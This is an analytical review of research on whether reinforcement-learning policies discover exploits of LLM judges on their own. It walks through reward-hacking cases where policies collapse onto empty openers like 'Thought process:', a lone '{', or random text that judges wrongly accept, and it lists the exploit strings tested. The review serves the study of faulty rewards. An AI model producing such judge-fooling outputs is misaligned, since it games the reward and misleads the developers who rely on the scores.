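# Evidence that policies trained by reinforcement learning discover exploits of their judges on their own

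## How a policy is trained against a judge, and what counts as a spontaneous exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it toward whatever scored well. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when a model can already write fluently, to improve it at particular tasks such as solving mathematics problems or answering medical questions. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy.

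A short program can sometimes score the policy's output, but often no program can, so developers use a second language model instead. This second model is a judge when its verdict on the output serves as the training reward.

Judges make mistakes, and training rewards the policy for outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the policy stopped solving problems and produced little except openers like "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. Nobody had set out to teach the policy this. A surprising amount of the published evidence on how often optimization alone leads to such a result is only indirect, for reasons that depend on how the training works.

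### The training loop

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The judge returns a verdict on each answer, and the training software converts it into a score. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. The process repeats with new prompts.

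In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a small but typical configuration of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. One run therefore produced 76,800 answers, far more than anyone will read. The correct answer affects the policy only through the judge's verdict, so a wrong verdict produces a wrong update, and nothing in the training loop detects the error.

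### Kinds of judge, and why anyone uses them

Developers don't rely only on rules, which avoid this weakness, because rules reject many correct answers and work only where there is an answer key. A program that compares the last line of a solution with the key will never accept "Thought process:" as a number. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs of this kind. When the programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. A policy that writes "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours" gets no reward. The problem was worse in general science, where one program recognized only 47% of the correct answers. For a poem or a piece of medical advice, there is no key to compare with.

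A model-based verifier is the closest substitute for a rule. It receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. Huang and colleagues used one to recheck only the answers that a rule had rejected. The policy they trained this way peaked at an average of 57.3% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, a modest improvement over the 55.0% reached with the rule alone.

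Preference judges work without a reference answer. In the older form, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to predict which one a person would pick. That model's score is the reward. When the preferences come from a language model instead of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

A rubric judge scores an open-ended answer against a written list of criteria. In the usual setup, as *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes it, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and a criterion (for instance, that the answer tells the patient when to seek emergency care), and replies True or False. Each criterion has a weight, which the answer earns if the reply is True.

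Step-level judges, also called process reward models, score a solution after each reasoning step instead of only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm described below, uses such a judge and credits each word of the solution with the sum of the rewards that come after it. Extra steps that score above average therefore raise the total.

### What one verdict is worth

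Most of the runs that matter here use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its predecessor trained a separate network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

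The update makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if the advantage is negative, and the advantage's magnitude determines how strong the update is.

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each it rejects, in a group of eight. If it accepts one answer, the average reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354. The accepted answer's advantage is then (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected answer's advantage is about −0.35. If the judge accepts seven, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is the same, so each accepted answer's advantage is only about 0.35 and the rejected answer's is about −2.47. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

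Lyu and colleagues give the general formula for a group of eight. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, divides by the population standard deviation instead of the sample one and gets √((1 − q) / q), or 2.65 and 0.38 in the two cases above. The choice makes little difference, because under either convention a lone accepted answer has seven times the advantage of each answer in a group where seven are accepted.

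Suppose a problem is too hard for the policy. Seven of its eight answers are honest attempts that fail, and the eighth is an empty phrase that the judge accepts by mistake. The empty phrase gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a correct solution would have got in its place, and training makes each of the honest attempts less likely.

Mroueh proves a general version of this for an idealized form of GRPO with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference copy of itself. Under mild assumptions, the share of answers that earn a reward settles above its starting level. Mroueh calls this the amplification of success, where "success" means only that the reward was 1. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO therefore also amplifies wrong answers if the judge accepts them.

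Mroueh's formula supports a slightly stronger reading. At each round, the new probability of an answer is its probability under the reference copy, multiplied by a factor that depends on the verdict alone (and then rescaled so that everything sums to one). On any given prompt, then, right answers and wrongly accepted answers grow by the same factor. And an answer whose starting probability is zero stays at zero. So when people write that a policy "discovers" an exploit, they mean something fairly humble. The policy has to stumble on the pattern by chance, and the judge has to accept it, before the update has anything to work with. (Lyu and colleagues call the product of those two frequencies the pattern's exposure.)

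In actual training, unlike in the theorem, groups are small, many runs drop the KL penalty, and the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. "Thought process:" can be reused on every problem, whereas a correct solution fits only one. That probably partly explains why an empty phrase can come to dominate a whole run, though the proof doesn't cover this.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

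An unreliable judge does not always ruin training, because the effect depends on whether its errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction precisely. An error is random if, once we know whether the answer is right, the chance of a wrong verdict does not depend on the question or on anything in the answer's text. An error is systematic if that chance does depend on either, as when a judge accepts every answer that contains a certain word.

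Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects 10% of right ones, in both cases at random. A wrong answer then earns 0.2 on average and a right answer 0.9. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect judge, so learning is slower but still favors right answers. Because the errors are random, no phrase or format earns more than any other, and the policy has nothing to exploit. Policies can learn despite a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a seven-billion-parameter policy still improved from about 5% to 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained on clean rewards.

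A judge might instead accept only 1% of wrong answers, all of which open with the same phrase. This judge looks far better at first, but the policy can learn to open every answer with that phrase, which raises the false-positive rate to close to 100%. The rate stays constant throughout training when errors are random, but changes with the policy when they are systematic. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse completely even when the initial false-positive rate was very low.

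Systematic false negatives are less harmful. If a judge rejects correct answers written in a particular format, training slows until the policy learns to avoid that format. Many systematic false positives are never exploited, because the policy doesn't produce the outputs that trigger them often enough for training to reinforce those outputs.

### When a gap counts as an exploit

Showing that a judge was wrong requires an independent check, which is a measure of real quality that gives the policy no reward, such as an exact-match rule, a stronger model, or human raters. A judge exploit is a pattern that the policy learns because the judge rewards it, even though the independent check does not score it well. In the worst case, most of the policy's outputs turn into one degenerate pattern, and the run has collapsed.

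*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. It defines hacking as occurring while bias is rising and true quality is flat or falling. This definition is a little too strict for this report, because a policy can learn an exploit while its true quality is still rising. Egashira and colleagues trained policies against a checker that accepted arithmetic answers close to the right one. The policies' real accuracy improved for a while, then stalled well below what a faultless checker produced. Quality rose even though the policies had learned to give approximate answers because the checker accepted them.

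Lyu and colleagues count an output as an exploit if it belongs to a known family of patterns, a hidden rule-based checker marks it wrong, and the judge accepts it. They also require the family's share of the outputs to be at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. Measuring from the starting level excludes the judge's original mistakes, leaving only what the policy learned.

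*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested an older idea, that optimizing a learned reward eventually lowers true quality. It used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, and then optimized policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell, following a curve fitted by d(α − β log d), where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and α and β are constants. However, the "true" quality in this experiment was only the large model's score, and the curve does not identify any pattern that the policy had learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall has since appeared in methods that use no separate reward model. On its own, a curve of that shape is therefore weak evidence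 that a policy found a flaw in a judge.

Optimizer failure can also be mistaken for an exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed after researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions. No phrase or format earned a special reward, so the policy had nothing to exploit. In another set of noisy runs, restoring clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy, recovered about six points of accuracy. With an exploit, the judge's reward should rise or stay high while the score on the independent check falls. If both fall together, the training setup is the more likely cause.

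A strict rule used as the independent check causes the opposite problem, because it can reject correct answers. If the judge accepts "180 minutes" and the rule does not, the judge is right, and their disagreement is not evidence of cheating. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 responses that rules had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Huang and colleagues found that rules miss more correct answers as the model writing the answers gets stronger. The gap between the judge's scores and the rule's could therefore widen as a policy improves, even if the policy exploits nothing. Lyu and colleagues guarded against this by having people grade 200 responses without seeing the checker's labels. The checker disagreed with the graders on five, all of which were correct answers that the policy had failed to put in the required box.

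Using a strong model as the check avoids that problem, but the model may share the judge's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues compared their training reward with verdicts from GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with human raters on 1,000 ordinary answers. But agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of agreement on degenerate ones. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o itself accepted a bare "Thought process:" as correct on 28.9% of the questions in one dataset. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with style. Some of their policies had clearly learned to game the judge, yet their scores barely fell on a general benchmark where another model compares answers in pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second model rewarded the same tricks. A shared weakness hides exploits, while a check with an opposing bias could show exploits that aren't there.

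The best protection against misclassifying exploits is to look at the outputs. A lone "{" is not a solution by any standard, but a long, confident, somewhat padded answer to a medical question is much harder to classify.

### Four grades of spontaneity

Even if an exploit is real, the policy may not have discovered it on its own. The literature mixes four kinds of evidence, which differ in what the researchers supplied.

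| Grade | The judge's flaw | The policy's habit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural run | Already there | Already there, or reached by chance | The collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues |
| Planted flaw | Researchers built it into the reward | Left alone | Egashira and colleagues reward any answer that contains a chosen word |
| Seeded policy | Already there | Researchers trained it in beforehand | Lyu and colleagues mix exploit strings into the policy's earlier training |
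| Exploit written by a human or a search program | Already there | None, since no policy trains on it | Zhao and colleagues feed ten fixed strings to a range of judges |

The most alarming numbers come from exploits written by a human or a search program, but these are the least relevant to whether policies discover exploits on their own. After their training run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues tried a list of strings on other judges, including a single blank space and the word for "solution" in several languages. Some large open models accepted one string, "Thought process:", 60% to 90% of the time. These tests show that the flaw exists, but not whether a policy would ever find it. Lyu and colleagues point to a judge that failed such tests at high rates but was not exploited when Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it.

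When researchers plant a flaw in a judge, the policy still has to find it on its own. The researchers decide only that the flaw exists, how much reward it gives and how simple it is. This gives them more control than they have in natural runs with rubric judges, which Wang and colleagues reasonably complain are very hard to interpret because nobody can observe true quality directly, several biases operate at once, and nobody knows when exploitation began. Researchers who built the bias themselves know what to look for and can identify the onset of exploitation, the training step at which it first passes a stated threshold. They can also tell when exploitation doesn't happen, as in two of the eight settings that Wang and colleagues tried. But a planted flaw cannot establish that real judges have flaws as simple and as rewarding to exploit.

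Researchers can instead seed the policy with an exploit pattern and leave the judge's own flaws as they are. Lyu and colleagues did this because their policy, a small one of 1.5 billion parameters, rarely produced such patterns by itself. Before any seeding, a known exploit pattern appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and training without seeding produced no exploit within 300 steps. Seeding let them test which of several available patterns the policy picks up in training, and whether making a pattern more frequent makes its exploitation more likely. They state that seeding does not model the spontaneous emergence of these patterns. Only their unseeded runs bear on spontaneity, and that negative result covers one small policy over a short stretch of training.

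The remaining runs are natural ones, in which nobody tampered with the judge or the policy. If the policy still converges on something worthless that the judge accepts, then optimization was sufficient to produce the exploit, given what the policy had already learned in earlier training. One well-documented case is enough to establish that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because researchers are more likely to write up a run that went spectacularly wrong than one in which the judge worked.

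Calling an exploit "natural" also means only that the researchers did not induce it on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers knew what was in the data, but the exploit would have seemed spontaneous to a developer who had collected the same solutions without checking them.

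## Collapse onto empty openings such as "Thought process:"

One of the clearest natural examples comes from an ordinary training run by Zhao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers from web pages. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family with about ten times as many parameters, and it was given a reference answer for every question.

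### The run

The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than GRPO. It adjusts the probability of each answer according to that answer's own reward (normalized here) and does not compare answers to the same prompt. The policy went through the questions once and wrote four answers to each, about 120,000 in all.

During training, the length of the answers dropped sharply to fewer than 30 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. The limit was 1,024. At the same time the KL divergence, the measure of drift behind the KL penalty, surged. Its formula is:

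KL divergence = the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer under the original model)

The KL penalty is zero if the policy hasn't changed from the original model, and it becomes large when the policy keeps producing something the original model hardly ever wrote. Zhao and colleagues included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and a rough calculation suggests why it didn't help. Suppose the original model would have answered with a bare "Thought Process:" once in 10,000 attempts, and the trained policy does so 94% of the time. The logarithm of that ratio is about 9, so the penalty on each such answer is about 0.09, which barely reduces the reward of 1 for an accepted answer. The starting frequency is invented because the paper doesn't report one, and normalizing the rewards changes the exact comparison.

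After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 other questions from the same collection. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. Another 3.00% of the answers were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The paper's appendix lists eleven more similar strings, including "Sure, I can help you solve this problem. Here's my thought process:", which appeared once. Together, the thirteen strings make up 99.24% of the answers. The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct.

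Zhao and colleagues report no independent check, but this case hardly needs one because a reply without an answer cannot match the reference.

The exploit was easy to discover. Models of this kind often begin a solution with a phrase like "Thought process:", so a policy produces the exploit whenever it stops writing after its first line. The empty phrase then only had to receive more reward on average than real attempts to solve the questions. The judge accepted it about nine times in ten, and a seven-billion-parameter model probably solves fewer of these questions than that.

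### Ten strings that people tried by hand

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested twelve judges directly, without the policy. They chose ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the entire answer to every question in five test sets and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

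Only two of the ten, "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", appear in the appendix's list of what the policy wrote after the collapse. The paper's introduction also attributes "Solution" to the policy. The researchers added the punctuation marks and the translations themselves. This policy did not find the often-cited exploit in which a judge accepts a lone colon, although a policy that Huang and colleagues trained against a mathematics verifier did settle on a single symbol.

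The table gives the percentage of questions on which "Thought process:" received a YES. The first column covers questions from many school and university subjects. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, MATH contains harder high-school problems, and AIME contains problems from a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Judge | Many subjects | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
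| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 14.7 | 24.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5 | 2.6 | 23.8 | 34.4 |
| General-Verifier | 17.3 | 37.9 | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| Omni-Judge | 54.1 | 7.7 | 38.6 | 1.5 |

The last two are small models that their developers trained specifically to grade answers. The general-purpose models all had instructions in their prompt to output NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, and those instructions already covered this case.

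A judge's false-positive rate varies with the kind of question, even for a single string. Claude 4 almost never seems to accept the phrase on the mixed subjects but accepts it on a third of the AIME problems. GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern. Someone who tested either model on one kind of question could badly misjudge how often it would accept the phrase when used as a reward on another.

These judges also date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may be much lower for newer models. Lyu and colleagues decided against training with one of their judges because it accepted these strings too rarely.

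### Why a larger judge was not always safer

Zhao and colleagues tested the whole Qwen2.5 family and found that larger judges were not consistently better at noticing that an answer was missing. The false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, high at 1.5 and 3 billion, low again at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion. Averaged over all ten strings and all five test sets, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of these empty responses and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%.

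They offer a tentative explanation for each range of model sizes. The smallest model probably just compares the text of the answer with the text of the reference and outputs NO when they look different. That makes it hard to fool but useless as a judge, and its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Slightly larger models can detect a loose similarity in meaning but can't check it, so they say YES too often. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters can make the comparison properly. The largest models, on this account, are capable enough to solve the problem themselves, so they compare the reference with their own solution and output YES when the two match, even though the policy never gave an answer.

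Zhao and colleagues had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. They partly tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference and had nothing to solve. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

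Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation well. They let the judges write out their reasoning before the verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the average false-positive rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K but barely moved on AIME, from 3.9% to 4.2%. A model of that size can solve grade-school arithmetic if it can write out its reasoning, but it can solve few AIME problems, so a judge that solves the question for itself would produce this pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that written reasoning and voting are unreliable defenses, which is true.

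Self-solving can't fully explain this, though. In the main tests the judges had to reply with a single word, and a model is unlikely to work out an AIME problem in one word. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted the word "Solution" on 90.9% of those problems. Perhaps a large model leans toward YES when it sees a question and a plausible reference answer with almost nothing between them. Any explanation based on size fits the Llama 3 models poorly, because the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions did about equally badly, at 76.9% and 80.6%.

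### The repaired judge

Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness through training. They drew 20,000 questions at random from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, usually something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labeled it as a wrong answer. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the original 160,000 examples plus these 20,000.

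None of the ten test strings was among the new examples, so the results reflect some generalization. The smaller repaired judge accepted the strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. On 500 ordinary answers, it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, so it had not learned to reject everything.

However, most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. An earlier team had fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model on those alone, which lowered its average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the 20,000 truncated answers helped mainly in the worst cases, reducing the highest rate for any combination of string and test set from 11.5% to 2.9%.

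Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges on the fixed strings and on standard grading benchmarks, but never used them as the reward in a new training run, so Gupta and Joshi list the repair as "tested only offline". This is a serious gap because a policy that can no longer get reward with "Thought process:" may still find another bad answer that the judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues also point out that they covered only phrases from the beginning of a solution. Phrases from the end, where a model claims to have checked its work, might be just as effective.

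### Ten runs instead of one

A single collapse could be an accident. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) repeated a similar experiment ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, was much smaller, and their judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was newer than the Qwen models Zhao and colleagues used. The judge again had a reference answer. They trained with GRPO on 500 problems from MATH for 500 steps, with four problems per step and four answers per problem, for 8,000 answers per run. As an independent check, they looked for the reference answer in the policy's text, either word for word or as a number equal to it. They counted an answer as a false positive if the judge accepted it but this check did not.

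Five of the ten runs passed 200 false positives, the threshold Li and colleagues set for collapse, and ended with very short or empty outputs. The other five produced some false positives but stayed below the threshold and kept writing answers of more normal length.

In one collapsed run that the paper describes in detail, the policy wrote coherent mathematics up to step 149, and then its answers quickly got shorter. At step 167 it answered a question about a number with 16 divisors by repeating the programming term "AuthProvider" more than 30 times, and the judge accepted this. According to Li and colleagues, the judge had made up the statement that the number was 120, which was the reference answer. By step 170 the policy was producing empty strings. Gupta and Joshi write that the collapsed runs mostly got stuck on empty outputs within about 170 steps, but that figure comes from this one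 run.

A second team, using a different algorithm, policy and judge, also saw a policy end up with worthless outputs that its judge sometimes rewarded. Nobody had shown the policy an exploit. However, these collapses are weaker evidence than the original one.

The threshold of 200 false positives is low, at only 2.5% of a run's answers. The run described above had 216, of which 200 were empty or nearly so. If it kept writing empty strings until step 500, it wrote more than 5,000 of them, and the judge accepted roughly 4%. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the judge accepted about 90%. A policy that settles on an output with a 4% success rate hasn't found a very good exploit, and it may be stuck. When all four answers to a problem are the same empty string, they should all get the same verdict, so GRPO gets no training signal from them.

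The way the policy reached the empty string also looks more like a breakdown than a search. Its answers went from coherent mathematics to gibberish to nothing within about 20 steps. The model was very small, and each update used only 16 answers. Li and colleagues also trained ten more policies against a copy of the judge that they had fine-tuned to reject a large set of exploit strings. None of these runs passed 200 false positives, and the average fell from 655 to 42. But answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average in two of the ten runs, compared with five of ten with the original judge, even though the fine-tuned judge seldom rewarded worthless outputs. With only ten runs per judge, the difference could be due to chance.

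The drop in false positives is much better supported, but it partly results from how collapse is measured, because a run that degenerates into empty strings will not count as a collapse if the judge rejects empty strings. The comparison does show that a repaired judge can hold up as a reward during training, which Zhao and colleagues never tested for theirs. The fine-tuning also generalized to empty answers. Across MATH and a repetition on GSM8K, the original judge accepted 11,594 of them and the fine-tuned judge accepted 74.

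On GSM8K, three of the ten runs with the original judge passed the threshold, but only one was a collapse in the usual sense. That run had 5,629 false positives among its 8,000 answers and ended with a policy that wrote nothing. It was as severe as the case of Zhao and colleagues, and it shows that the judge could very readily accept empty answers on some problems. The other two runs had 275 and 236 false positives, but about 80% of the answers that the judge accepted were right, and the policies were still writing 30 to 40 words at the end. Li and colleagues report that 88% of all false positives were empty strings, but that figure pools both datasets, and the collapsed GSM8K run supplied more than two-fifths of the total.

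### Other policies and other judges

In smaller experiments, Li and colleagues also varied the policy and the judge. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against the original judge three times. The runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so none reached the threshold, and 85% of the answers that the judge accepted were correct. A stronger policy earns more of its reward from correct answers, so an exploit has less of an advantage over real solutions. But the policy trained by Zhao and colleagues had the same number of parameters and collapsed completely, so size alone does not prevent collapse.

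With General-Verifier as the judge, all five runs of the small policy collapsed, and about half of each run's 8,000 answers were false positives. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before it decides, and when the policy's solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge supplied one in that reasoning and then approved it. This small judge's behavior is close to the self-solving that Zhao and colleagues suspected in large judges.

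The small policy did not collapse when trained against Omni-Judge, because this judge rejected the policy's empty, garbled and ordinary wrong answers. Yet in tests by Zhao and colleagues, Omni-Judge had accepted a single blank space on 49.4% of the MATH problems, and General-Verifier had accepted it on 66.8%. Anyone who had read only those tests would have expected both judges to fail in training, but only General-Verifier did. However, a blank space isn't quite an empty string, and the two teams may have formatted the judge's input differently.

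## A mathematics verifier that became more accurate and then was exploited

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier, which made it more accurate at judging mathematics answers. But when they used it as a training reward, the policy learned to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of random characters, which the verifier marked as correct. The less accurate model they started from did not cause this problem. Unlike the "Thought process:" run, these runs had an independent check throughout, so we can see roughly when the reward stopped tracking real quality.

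### A rule first, then a model

The researchers wanted a model-based verifier because rules reject too many correct answers. They cite an average loss of 14%, but that matches only the simplest of the three rule-based programs they tested, which mostly compares strings of text. The program they used in training, from Hugging Face, can also interpret mathematical notation. It rejected about 7% of correct answers on average, and about 6% on DeepScaleR, the collection of mathematics problems used for the main runs. A better verifier could therefore recover fewer correct answers in those runs than the 14% figure suggests.

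A small language model recognizes many correct answers that a rule misses, but it makes other mistakes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before deciding, recognized only 77% of the correct DeepScaleR answers when used alone. The paper suggests that small models can overthink easy cases.

Huang and colleagues therefore combined the rule and the model in a hybrid verifier, in which the model rechecks only the answers that the rule rejects. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid accepted about 97% of the correct answers, and almost 99% of the answers it accepted were correct.

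Under this arrangement, the model can overturn a rule's rejection but never its acceptance. This prevents the model from rejecting answers that are plainly right, but it gives no protection against answers that are plainly wrong. A rule would reject "{" every time and pass it to the model, so the model alone would decide whether to accept the output of a policy that writes nothing but "{".

### How the verifier improved

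To improve the small verifier model in the hybrid, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 DeepScaleR problems and had a much larger model write eight solutions to each. GPT-4o labeled each solution right or wrong, and the small verifier then judged each one several times. They kept only the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's labels, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned the verifier on the roughly 20,000 that remained.

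They measured the improvement on answers that the rule had rejected, since only those reach the model. Averaged over four collections of problems, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and recall (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. On DeepScaleR itself, recall rose less, from 0.50 to 0.58, and precision fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69. In the complete hybrid, the two versions performed almost identically because the rule accepts most correct answers before they reach the model.

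GPT-4o labeled both the tuning data and the test data, so the verifier's higher measured accuracy means that it agreed more often with GPT-4o about ordinary answers.

These numbers are also very weak evidence of how the verifier treats a "{". Suppose that the rule has rejected 1,000 answers and that 100 of them are right, roughly the share that the paper's random-guessing baseline implies for DeepScaleR. With a recall of 0.58, the tuned verifier accepts 58 of the right answers. Its precision of 0.69 means that it accepts about 84 answers in total, so 26 of them are wrong. Its false-positive rate on ordinary wrong answers is therefore 26 out of 900, or about 3%. The same calculation gives about 2% for the untuned version. Both rates are low, but they apply to a capable model's genuine attempts to solve the problems. The solutions used for the tuning were also genuine attempts, written by a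 larger model, so the verifier probably saw few empty or garbled answers there.

### The runs

Huang and colleagues used GRPO with no KL penalty to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. By iteration 450 it had written about 3.7 million answers, about thirty times as many as in the whole "Thought process:" run. Each run took about three days on 32 high-end GPUs.

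For the independent check, the researchers had each checkpoint of the policy answer 1,000 of the training problems and scored the answers with GPT-4o. They also tested the policy on six mathematics benchmarks.

The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score with the rule alone and with the hybrid that used the untuned verifier. With the hybrid that used the tuned verifier, it stayed close for about 450 iterations, then rose sharply while GPT-4o's score did not. Toward the end of training, GPT-4o's score fell steeply and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. This looks like a real exploit, because a breakdown in optimization should have lowered the training reward too.

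The outputs confirm that the policy was exploiting the verifier. Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as "{", or long stretches of meaningless text. In one example in the paper, the verifier copies a string of random characters into its reasoning and then concludes that the string is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

Nobody had planted either pattern, so this counts as a natural run. The paper doesn't trace how the policy first came to write them. The policy could easily have produced a stray brace by accident, because final answers are usually written inside braces, but the random text is harder to explain.

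GPT-4o is an imperfect check for this kind of output. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. But if GPT-4o also accepted some of the policy's "{" answers in the exploited run, its score was too high and the real gap was wider than the measured one. Tuning the verifier to agree with GPT-4o should also have narrowed the measured gap, but the two still diverged.

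The weakness matters more for the runs that looked healthy, because a policy could in principle fool both the verifier and GPT-4o. The benchmark scores make this unlikely, since the benchmarks have answer keys and a policy that had switched to writing "{" would fail almost every question.

### Best checkpoints can hide a collapse

Huang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Skywork-OR1, another collection of mathematics problems, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. On these two datasets they compared the rule, the tuned verifier and General-Verifier, a small reasoning judge that Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used in their experiments. For the two mathematics collections, the table gives the average score of each run's best checkpoint on the six benchmarks. The last row gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level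 science questions.

| Training problems | Before training | Rule alone | Rule + untuned verifier | Rule + tuned verifier | Rule + General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | not run | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | not run | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The DeepScaleR row of the table reports the run at its best and leaves out the collapse, so the tuned verifier seems to have done slightly better than the rule. A developer who saved the best checkpoint and never looked at the later ones might conclude that the verifier was mediocre but safe.

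On Skywork-OR1, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's score at step 400 of 700, and the best checkpoint scored more than three points lower than the one trained with the rule. On WebInstruct-Verified, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy scored half a point lower than before training.

The early onset on WebInstruct-Verified may be related to the rule, which missed more than half of the correct answers there. Honest solutions were therefore more likely to depend on the model for their reward and less certain to receive it. But with one run per collection, the difference in timing could also be chance.

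The paper reports no random seeds or repeated runs. The exploitation of the tuned verifier still does not look accidental, because it happened on three collections of problems. The contrast with the untuned verifier is less certain, because that verifier was used as a reward in only one run, on DeepScaleR, and a second run might have gone differently. Its 2.3-point advantage over the rule also comes from single runs, and one competition with 30 problems accounts for more than a third of it.

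Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that model-based verifiers are susceptible to exploitation "particularly after fine-tuning". This generalizes too far from one verifier. General-Verifier was also fine-tuned for grading, and on the answers that the rule rejected it was much more accurate than the tuned verifier, with precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.86. Yet they report no exploitation in any of the three runs that used General-Verifier. So neither accuracy nor fine-tuning is enough to make a verifier exploitable, and neither guarantees safety.

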